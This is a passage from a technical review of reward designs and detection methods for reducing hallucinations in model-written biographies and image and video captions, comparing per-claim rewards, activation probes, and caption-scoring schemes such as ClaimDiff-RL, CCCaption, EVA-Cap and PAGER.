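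Wen and colleagues trained two models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, to compare rewarding each claim separately with adding the same rewards into one score. The table gives the average numbers of true and false claims, and the share of biography prompts that the model answered.

| Model and reward | HotpotQA, true / false | Biographies, true / false | Biographies answered |
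|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 4.6 / 2.4 | 17.6 / 12.5 | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one score | 3.6 / 1.4 | 15.9 / 9.3 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, by claim | 6.2 / 2.1 | 17.3 / 11.0 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 9.1 / 4.8 | 20.9 / 23.1 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one score | 8.1 / 4.3 | 20.2 / 20.0 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, by claim | 7.3 / 3.7 | 17.5 / 15.5 | 59% |

On HotpotQA, rewarding each claim separately increased Llama's true claims by a third and reduced its false ones, whereas giving each answer a single score reduced both. But Qwen lost more true claims with separate rewards than with a single score, and both models declined more of the biography requests.

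Wen and colleagues report the highest average precision on biographies when each claim is rewarded separately. For Llama, the average was 55.8% with this method and 51.6% with one score for the whole biography. The counts in the table reverse the order, giving 61% for separate rewards and 63% for one score, probably because they give long biographies more weight. Rewarding claims separately seems to help, but the advantage is small enough to depend on how we average.

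### How well confidence separates true claims from false

To keep the right claims, a model needs a signal of which ones are true. The obvious candidate is its confidence, the probability it gives to the words it writes. A common measure of how well confidence separates correct items from incorrect ones is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

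On SALT's tasks with a single correct output, Amit and colleagues found that many models scored only 0.45 to 0.7 on comparisons between single units of the same answer. Scores can be higher when the units come from different answers, because a model may be more confident on easy problems, but that doesn't help it choose among the claims in one biography.

Confidence predicted correctness better for larger units, such as a whole row of a matrix. Scores based on token probabilities also did better than asking models to state their confidence. Reasoning made answers more accurate but lowered AUROC by 23%, which is a concern for any method that relies on a reasoning model to judge its own claims.

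SALT can't settle the question for facts, because a wrong matrix entry is a different kind of error from a wrong birth date. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect hallucinated names, dates, citations and similar details in long factual answers. Measures based on token probabilities reached an AUROC of at most 0.76 on these answers, compared with 0.94 on short trivia questions.

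Probes did much better on the long answers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on examples labeled through web searches. The probes scored about 0.86, or about 0.90 with some extra fine-tuning of the model. The best probes caught around 70% of the false details while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones.

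Suppose an answer contains 80 true details and 20 false ones. Removing the details such a probe flags would leave 72 true and six false, raising precision from 80% to 92%. Using token probabilities instead would remove only about a third of the false details for the same loss of true ones, so precision would rise to about 84%. If the answer had 30 true details and 70 false ones, even the probe would leave 27 true and 21 false. Selection therefore works best on answers that are already fairly accurate.

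More correct answers are lost when one suspicious word stops the whole answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues found that a meaningful reduction in hallucination required giving up about half of the correct answers.

A probe trained on one model worked nearly as well on text from another. It may therefore be partly detecting the kinds of detail that tend to be false, such as obscure citations, rather than what one particular model has learned. Or the models may have similar gaps in their knowledge.

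The training methods learn from claims that a checker has already labeled, so they don't have to rely on raw confidence. Li and colleagues' truthfulness model judged 83% of claims correctly on a test set that was half true and half false. The 14B starting model scored 81% with only a few examples in its prompt, so it had most of this ability before fine-tuning. However, the truthfulness model's training data left out claims for which Wikipedia had too little evidence, and these are probably harder to judge. Calibration-Aware Generation has an easier task in one respect, since it labels whole sentences instead of single claims.

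### Using activations as the reward

If a model's activations contain a better signal than its words, they could also provide the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Features as Rewards* (2026). When a probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and that score is the main part of the reward. These probes were trained on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had web search. They read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model in training can't learn to evade them by changing its own.

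This reward applies to the corrections and not to the answer, so it does not directly train the model to write less. After training, the model made 63.4 claims per answer on its own, compared with 63.6 before, and hallucinated 10% less.

The paper's headline figure is a much larger reduction of 58%, but that requires the probes to keep running while the model answers, and the best of 32 attempts to be used for each correction. The corrections themselves account for 13 points of the 58. Another 35 come from inserting them into the answer as the model writes, which makes the text that follows more accurate. Answers with inserted corrections averaged 59.1 claims, so the model may have avoided some errors by leaving claims out.

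Even without the reinforcement learning, inserting corrections reduced later hallucination by about 25%. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of its own research, suggests that the corrections prevent follow-on errors or make the model more likely to be factual. The second explanation fits better with GPT-4o's biographies, where a planted error barely affected the accuracy of later claims.

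The experiment also shows that Gemma's written judgments miss information in its activations. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 possible corrections for each flagged claim, then picked one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The corrections picked using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those picked using the ratings. Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not use such information when it writes. For instance, earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or the model may not treat the task as requiring strict accuracy, since people also ask it for fiction.

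## Image and video captions: invention against omission

Omissions are easier to count in captions than in biographies because the picture limits what a complete answer could contain. A person can list most of what a photograph of a café shows, but not every true statement about Ada Lovelace. Researchers can therefore count both the details a caption invents and the details it leaves out, and check whether captions that invent less also omit more.

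A list of what an image shows is never quite complete, since even a plain photograph contains more bricks and shadows than anyone would describe, and two people would choose different details. But a checker with the photograph can usually see whether a claim about it is true, such as whether the café has an awning. This is harder with a text claim about an obscure judge, because a checker that finds no evidence for it can't tell whether it is false.

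### Comparing captions one difference at a time

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward built on both counts. The experiments on end-of-sequence training counted only objects, but this reward also covers colors, numbers, positions and written text. The model in training is Qwen3-VL-32B, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on captions by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini also writes a reference caption for each training image and acts as the judge:

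1. Gemini compares the trained model's caption with the reference caption and lists the differences.
2. It checks each difference against the image. Either caption can be wrong, or both, or neither, so a true detail that is missing from the reference doesn't count as an error.
3. It rates the severity of each error. By default, a false statement has a weight of 1.6, an omission 1.25 and a lapse of style 1.

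Let D be the number of differences, E the weighted errors in the trained model's caption, E′ those in the reference caption, and w the largest weight. The "relative" reward is then

R = 1/2 − (E − E′)/(2wD)

Suppose Gemini finds five differences between two captions of the café. The trained model's caption miscounts the chairs and omits the menu board, while the reference omits a dog. E is 2.85, E′ is 1.25 and R is 0.40. Leaving out the chairs would have raised R to 0.42, while counting them correctly would have removed one difference and raised R to 0.50.

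A guess about the chairs therefore helps on average if it has more than a 22% chance of being right. In general, when the two captions are otherwise equally good, this threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the weight of an omission to the weight of a false statement. The table compares three sets of weights on 160 images with captions written by people.

| Weights (style, omission, false) | Threshold for guessing | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
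|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With equal weights, a wrong guess is penalized no more than an omission, so the model invents the most and omits the least. Moving from the first row to the second removes about two false claims for each extra omission, and moving from the second to the third removes 1.75. The second row therefore suits someone who considers an omission twice as bad as an invention, and the third suits someone who considers them equally bad.

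The threshold hardly changes between the last two rows, but omissions rise by a fifth. Some of that rise may come from chance differences between training runs.

A second version, the "actor-only" reward, ignores errors in the reference caption and equals 1 − E/(wD). The two versions differ most when the trained model mentions a true detail that the reference caption leaves out, because the relative reward counts that omission against the reference and so raises the model's score. This probably explains why the relative reward produced the longest captions and kept omissions low, while the actor-only reward reduced hallucination more.

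Both versions need safeguards against captions that make no definite claims. A caption with no differences from the reference gets a neutral reward instead of the full reward. The reward also falls by about 10% for each hedge, such as "possibly" or "red or orange", beyond one per 90 words. Without this penalty, hedges were about twice as frequent.

### How a single score shortened captions

The researchers also trained the same starting model with a simpler reward, in which Gemini scored the whole caption from 0 to 10. Hallucinations fell quickly and the reward rose quickly, but captions became much shorter and omitted more facts. These effects were stronger when Gemini scored the caption without a reference.

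This happened even though Gemini's instructions listed coverage as a scoring criterion. The instructions also said to penalize hallucination more than omission, which presumably contributed. But a judge without a reference also has trouble detecting what a caption leaves out. When Gemini assessed one model's captions with a human reference caption, it found 1.52 false claims and 0.80 missing facts per image. Without the reference, it found 0.97 and 0.44 in the same captions. Part of the gap comes from the instructions, which told Gemini to overlook minor background details when it had no reference. Still, a model is penalized little for omitting facts if the judge doesn't detect that they are missing.

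Capability, a separate captioning benchmark, also shows the damage. These are F1 scores.

| Training | Average | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Single score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Single score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 |
| Relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 |

Numbers of objects are easy to get wrong and easy to leave out, so it makes sense that the shorter captions lost most there.

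Three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and agreed with 87% of them. But the correlation between Gemini's and GPT-5.2's counts for each image was only 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts. Omissions in captions can be counted, but people and models still have to decide which facts were worth including.

Gemini also wrote the fine-tuning captions and the references, supplied the rewards and did the final counting. For the final count, it looks for differences from a reference caption, much like in the claim-by-claim reward, so the count may favor models trained with that reward. The Capability results are therefore a useful second check, and they also show that the single score does harm.

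### Rewarding completeness and correctness together

*CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also splits the reward in two, but doesn't need a reference caption. For the completeness reward, four models write questions about each image, and about ten remain after filtering. A judge tries to answer some of them from the caption alone, and the reward is the share it gets right. For the correctness reward, the method takes up to five statements from the caption, and a judge scores each one against the image.

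The combined reward gives completeness a weight of 0.05 and correctness 0.95. With five questions and five statements, answering one more question raises the reward by 0.01, while one statement changing from right to wrong lowers it by 0.19. Tang and colleagues explain this imbalance by the rarity of hallucinations. Training uses only differences between captions of the same image, so if most of those captions have almost the same correctness score, completeness can still determine which one ranks higher.

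The small model Qwen3-VL-2B was trained with each of the two parts of the reward separately and with both together. ChartQA consists of charts, and OCRBench consists of images that contain text.

| Reward | ChartQA completeness | ChartQA correctness | OCRBench completeness | OCRBench correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
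| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

On images with text (OCRBench), rewarding correctness alone raised correctness by about one point but lowered completeness by nearly ten. On charts, it lowered neither score. Rewarding completeness alone did not raise completeness on OCRBench, which suggests that results vary between runs or that the training questions suited charts better. Only combining the two rewards improved both correctness and completeness on both kinds of image.

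Across nine sets of images for each measure, the combination raised completeness from 50.1 to 52.8 but correctness only from 70.2 to 70.6. Correctness may have improved less because the model judging it is another copy of Qwen3-VL-2B. That copy can't reliably catch mistakes about details too small or unclear for it to recognize, and the model in training is most likely to invent those same details.

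CapRL, an earlier method that rewards only completeness, shows the opposite risk. It raised the starting model's completeness from 45.8 to 51.1 but lowered its correctness from 67.8 to 66.9. Its reward checks only whether the caption answers the questions, so it does not penalize false details that the questions don't cover.

### Fewer hallucinations or fewer words?

Video captions can also omit events and speech. In *EVA-Cap*, Shi, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to describe videos with sound. They rewarded it for covering the events in a reference caption, attributing them to the right characters and matching sounds to what is on screen at the time.

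On a test set from video-SALMONN 2, an earlier project, their model missed 17.6% of events and had a hallucination rate of 17.0%. HumanOmniV2 would rank first on hallucination alone, with the lowest rate of all the systems compared, 12.3%, but it missed 49.2% of events. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher hallucination rate, 13.3%, and missed only 18.1% of events.

Shi and colleagues also tested adding precision to the reward in a shorter training run that otherwise rewarded only completeness. Precision is the share of the caption's events that the reference caption supports. The last column is the number of hallucinations per 1,000 tokens multiplied by the average length.

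| Model | Tokens | Hallucination rate | Miss rate | Hallucinations per 1,000 tokens | Hallucinations per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 633 | – | – | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Completeness reward | 748 | 17.7% | 19.0% | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Completeness and precision | 625 | 16.2% | 20.9% | 8.9 | 5.6 |

Adding the precision term lowered the hallucination rate but raised the miss rate and slightly increased the number of hallucinations per 1,000 tokens. On a separate test that used the captions to answer questions about the videos, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 51.6%. Shi and colleagues concluded that the term mainly made the model more conservative, and they left it out.

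The hallucination rate apparently divides the number of hallucinations by the number of events in the video, which doesn't depend on the caption's length. In the second row, 6.1 hallucinations are 17.7% of about 34, and in the third, 5.6 are 16.2% of about 34. If so, the rate is effectively a count, and it can fall just because the caption contains fewer statements.

Hallucinations per token have a different problem, because a caption can describe the same events in fewer words. If each video has 34 events, the captions covered about 27.7 of them before the precision term and 27.1 after it, in 17% fewer tokens. Hallucinations made up about 18% of all the covered and invented events before, and about 17% after. (This treats the listed events as the only true ones, so it is only a rough estimate of precision.)

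The same training change therefore reduced hallucinations per caption by 8%, increased hallucinations per token by 10%, and left the share of described events that were hallucinated almost the same. None of these results is strong evidence that the model became more accurate, although the per-caption reduction would look like progress if published alone.

### Where long captions go wrong

If a caption has to be long, a model can also avoid errors by writing sentences too vague to be false. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this vagueness at each point in a caption. They used 198 images with dense human-written descriptions and tested six captioning models from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families.

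A language model splits each human description into claims, and a second language model finds the sentences in the caption being tested that support or contradict those claims. A sentence counts as supported if it supports at least one claim, contradicted if it only contradicts claims, and generic if it does neither, like "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant". The researchers divided each caption into quarters by number of sentences. The table averages the six models, with more weight on sentences that match more claims or finer details. The last column leaves out the generic sentences.

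| Quarter of caption | Supported | Contradicted | Generic | Contradicted share of non-generic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52.7% | 37.0% | 10.3% | 41% |
| Second | 45.3% | 47.3% | 7.4% | 51% |
| Third | 43.4% | 46.8% | 9.9% | 52% |
| Fourth | 33.3% | 38.6% | 28.1% | 54% |

Contradictions are most common in the middle of a caption, where models move from the main objects to finer details. Generic text nearly triples near the end. Hu and colleagues call this a substitution because three of the six models contradict the reference less often in the last quarter than in the first.

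The last column shows that among sentences specific enough to match a claim, the contradicted share keeps rising to the end, and it is higher in the last quarter than in the first for all six models. The text becomes vaguer, but its specific statements don't become more reliable. LLaVA-1.5 is the extreme case. The contradicted share of its specific text rises from 42% in the first quarter to 70% in the last. The contradicted share of all its text falls slightly, from 36% to 34%, because over half of the last quarter is generic.

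Counting false claims per sentence or per caption would therefore miss much of the decline. Adding vague sentences lowers the per-sentence count without changing the per-caption count. Precision is safer if the checker drops vague sentences before counting, as VeriScore is designed to do, but it still doesn't penalize them for wasting the reader's time. True but irrelevant sentences in text answers are harder to filter out because they contain checkable claims.

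A sentence labelled "generic" could also be a correct detail that the human description left out. To check this, two volunteers compared about 100 late sentences with this label from Qwen3-VL-4B with the images. They judged 88% to be filler, 8% to be correct details missing from the description and 4% to be wrong. In a separate check of 150 sentences labelled "contradicted" from all six models, 93% did conflict with the image. The labels therefore seem sound, at least for these samples.

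Hu and colleagues also ran human descriptions through the same procedure and found almost no contradictions and no vague endings. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence about human writing, because they compared each description with claims taken from that same description. The tests of newer models are more informative. In captions by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the generic share was 12 to 13 points higher in the last quarter than in the first, so vague endings aren't confined to small models.

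### Training against vague endings

The same paper introduces PAGER, a reward for reinforcement learning with four terms:

- A claim from the human description earns 1 point if the caption supports it and loses 0.5 if the caption contradicts it. An omission costs nothing. The method weights claims by type and divides by the total weight.
- Supported fine details in the middle half of the caption earn a bonus of 30%.
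- Generic sentences in the last quarter cost up to 0.2 points in total.
- Captions lose points for exceeding a length limit, which is higher for images with more claims.

Under the first term, a claim is worth stating if its chance of being right is above one third. Details that the human description neither mentions nor contradicts aren't penalized, even if they are false. A model could therefore avoid both penalties by replacing a vague ending with invented objects that didn't conflict with the description. This doesn't seem to have happened much. Of the late sentences that matched no claim, the volunteers judged 4% wrong before training and 5% after.

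The table shows the last quarter of captions by Qwen3-VL-4B before and after this training, and after two other ways of training the same model. Here every sentence has equal weight. The lengths are averages for IIW-400, one of the two image sources.

| Training | Tokens | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 257 | 29.0% | 29.8% | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on captions | 131 | 29.6% | 26.7% | 43.7% |
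| CapRL | 475 | 39.5% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| PAGER | 412 | 43.6% | 23.5% | 32.9% |

PAGER reduced both contradictions and generic text in the last quarter of the caption, while captions got 60% longer. It also reduced the mid-caption rise in contradictions from 9.6 points to 3.6. Before training, the contradicted share of non-generic sentences rose from 38% in the first quarter to 51% in the last. After training, it fell from 38% to 35%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a checker not used in training, gave very similar results.

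Hu and colleagues also tried rewarding late detail in general, using a single reward that increased toward the end of the caption, but this didn't work as well. Generic text fell a little further, to 30.7% of the last quarter, but contradictions rose to 29.1%. Pushing a model to be specific when it has little reliable information to add makes it invent details, as GPT-4o did when asked for 400 words about someone's childhood.

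PAGER's longer captions contain surprisingly few extra facts. On IIW-400, the untrained model's captions contain 5.46 facts per 100 tokens and PAGER's contain 3.43. Given their average lengths, that is about 14 facts per caption for both. On DOCCI, the other source of images, PAGER's captions are 85% longer but contain only about 14 facts, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

The paper prints captions of an arcade machine for the racing game *Cruis'n World*. The untrained model's caption ends with the "retro atmosphere" of the scene. PAGER's caption is far longer and describes the coin slots, the pedal and the change machine, but it ends by summarizing colors it has mostly already given and remarking that it contains no speculation. CapRL's caption misreads the title as "Crashin' World", and this error leads it to suggest that the game is a version of *Crash Bandicoot*.

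Five volunteers ranked PAGER's caption first in 78% of 500 comparisons with captions from CapRL and the fine-tuned model. The volunteers were friends and acquaintances of the researchers, but they didn't know which model had written each caption. The comparisons left out the untrained model, so they don't show how much readers gain from the additional 155 tokens.

### Do longer captions hallucinate more?

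Researchers disagree about whether longer image captions contain more hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that found no increase in longer descriptions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper by the company DatologyAI, cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that found more hallucinations in longer captions. Lee and colleagues also found that as a caption grows, the model relies more on the text it has already written and less on the image.

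As with contradictions in stories, a longer caption can contain more false claims even if the share of its claims that are false stays the same, so the dispute is about that share.

Evidence from within captions favors Lee and colleagues. In the position study, specific statements were less accurate after the first quarter of the caption in all six models. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* found the same pattern for invented objects. Most of the drop in accuracy in the position study came between the first and second quarters, much as the precision of GPT-4o's biographies fell mainly in the first 200 words.

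EVA-Cap and PAGER both made captions longer without making them less accurate by their own measures, so accuracy doesn't have to fall as captions get longer. But training changed what these models describe and how carefully, as well as how much they write, so the results don't show what happens when the same model simply writes more.

Shi and colleagues also grouped the captions on their video test by length and compared hallucination rates with those of DiaDem, another captioning model.

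| Caption length in tokens | DiaDem | EVA-Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Under 700 | 18.6% | 17.4% |
| 700 to 999 | 17.7% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 or more | 14.9% | 17.0% |

Neither model hallucinated more in its longer captions, and DiaDem hallucinated less in them. This seems to support Zhou and colleagues only weakly, because the groups contain different videos, which makes the comparison better evidence about the two models than about length. Longer captions probably describe videos with more events, and if the hallucination rate is measured per event, it can stay level or fall while the number of false statements rises.

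When accuracy does fall within a caption, the image's weakening influence is only one possible cause. Captions usually start with large, obvious objects and move on to small or unclear ones, so later claims may be less accurate because they are harder to get right. This would be the visual counterpart of facts exhaustion. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking a model to describe the same small object at the beginning of one caption and at the end of another, much as Zhao and colleagues kept the career section of a biography constant and varied what came before it. If the description is less accurate at the end, length itself causes errors; otherwise, the difficulty of the details explains the decline.
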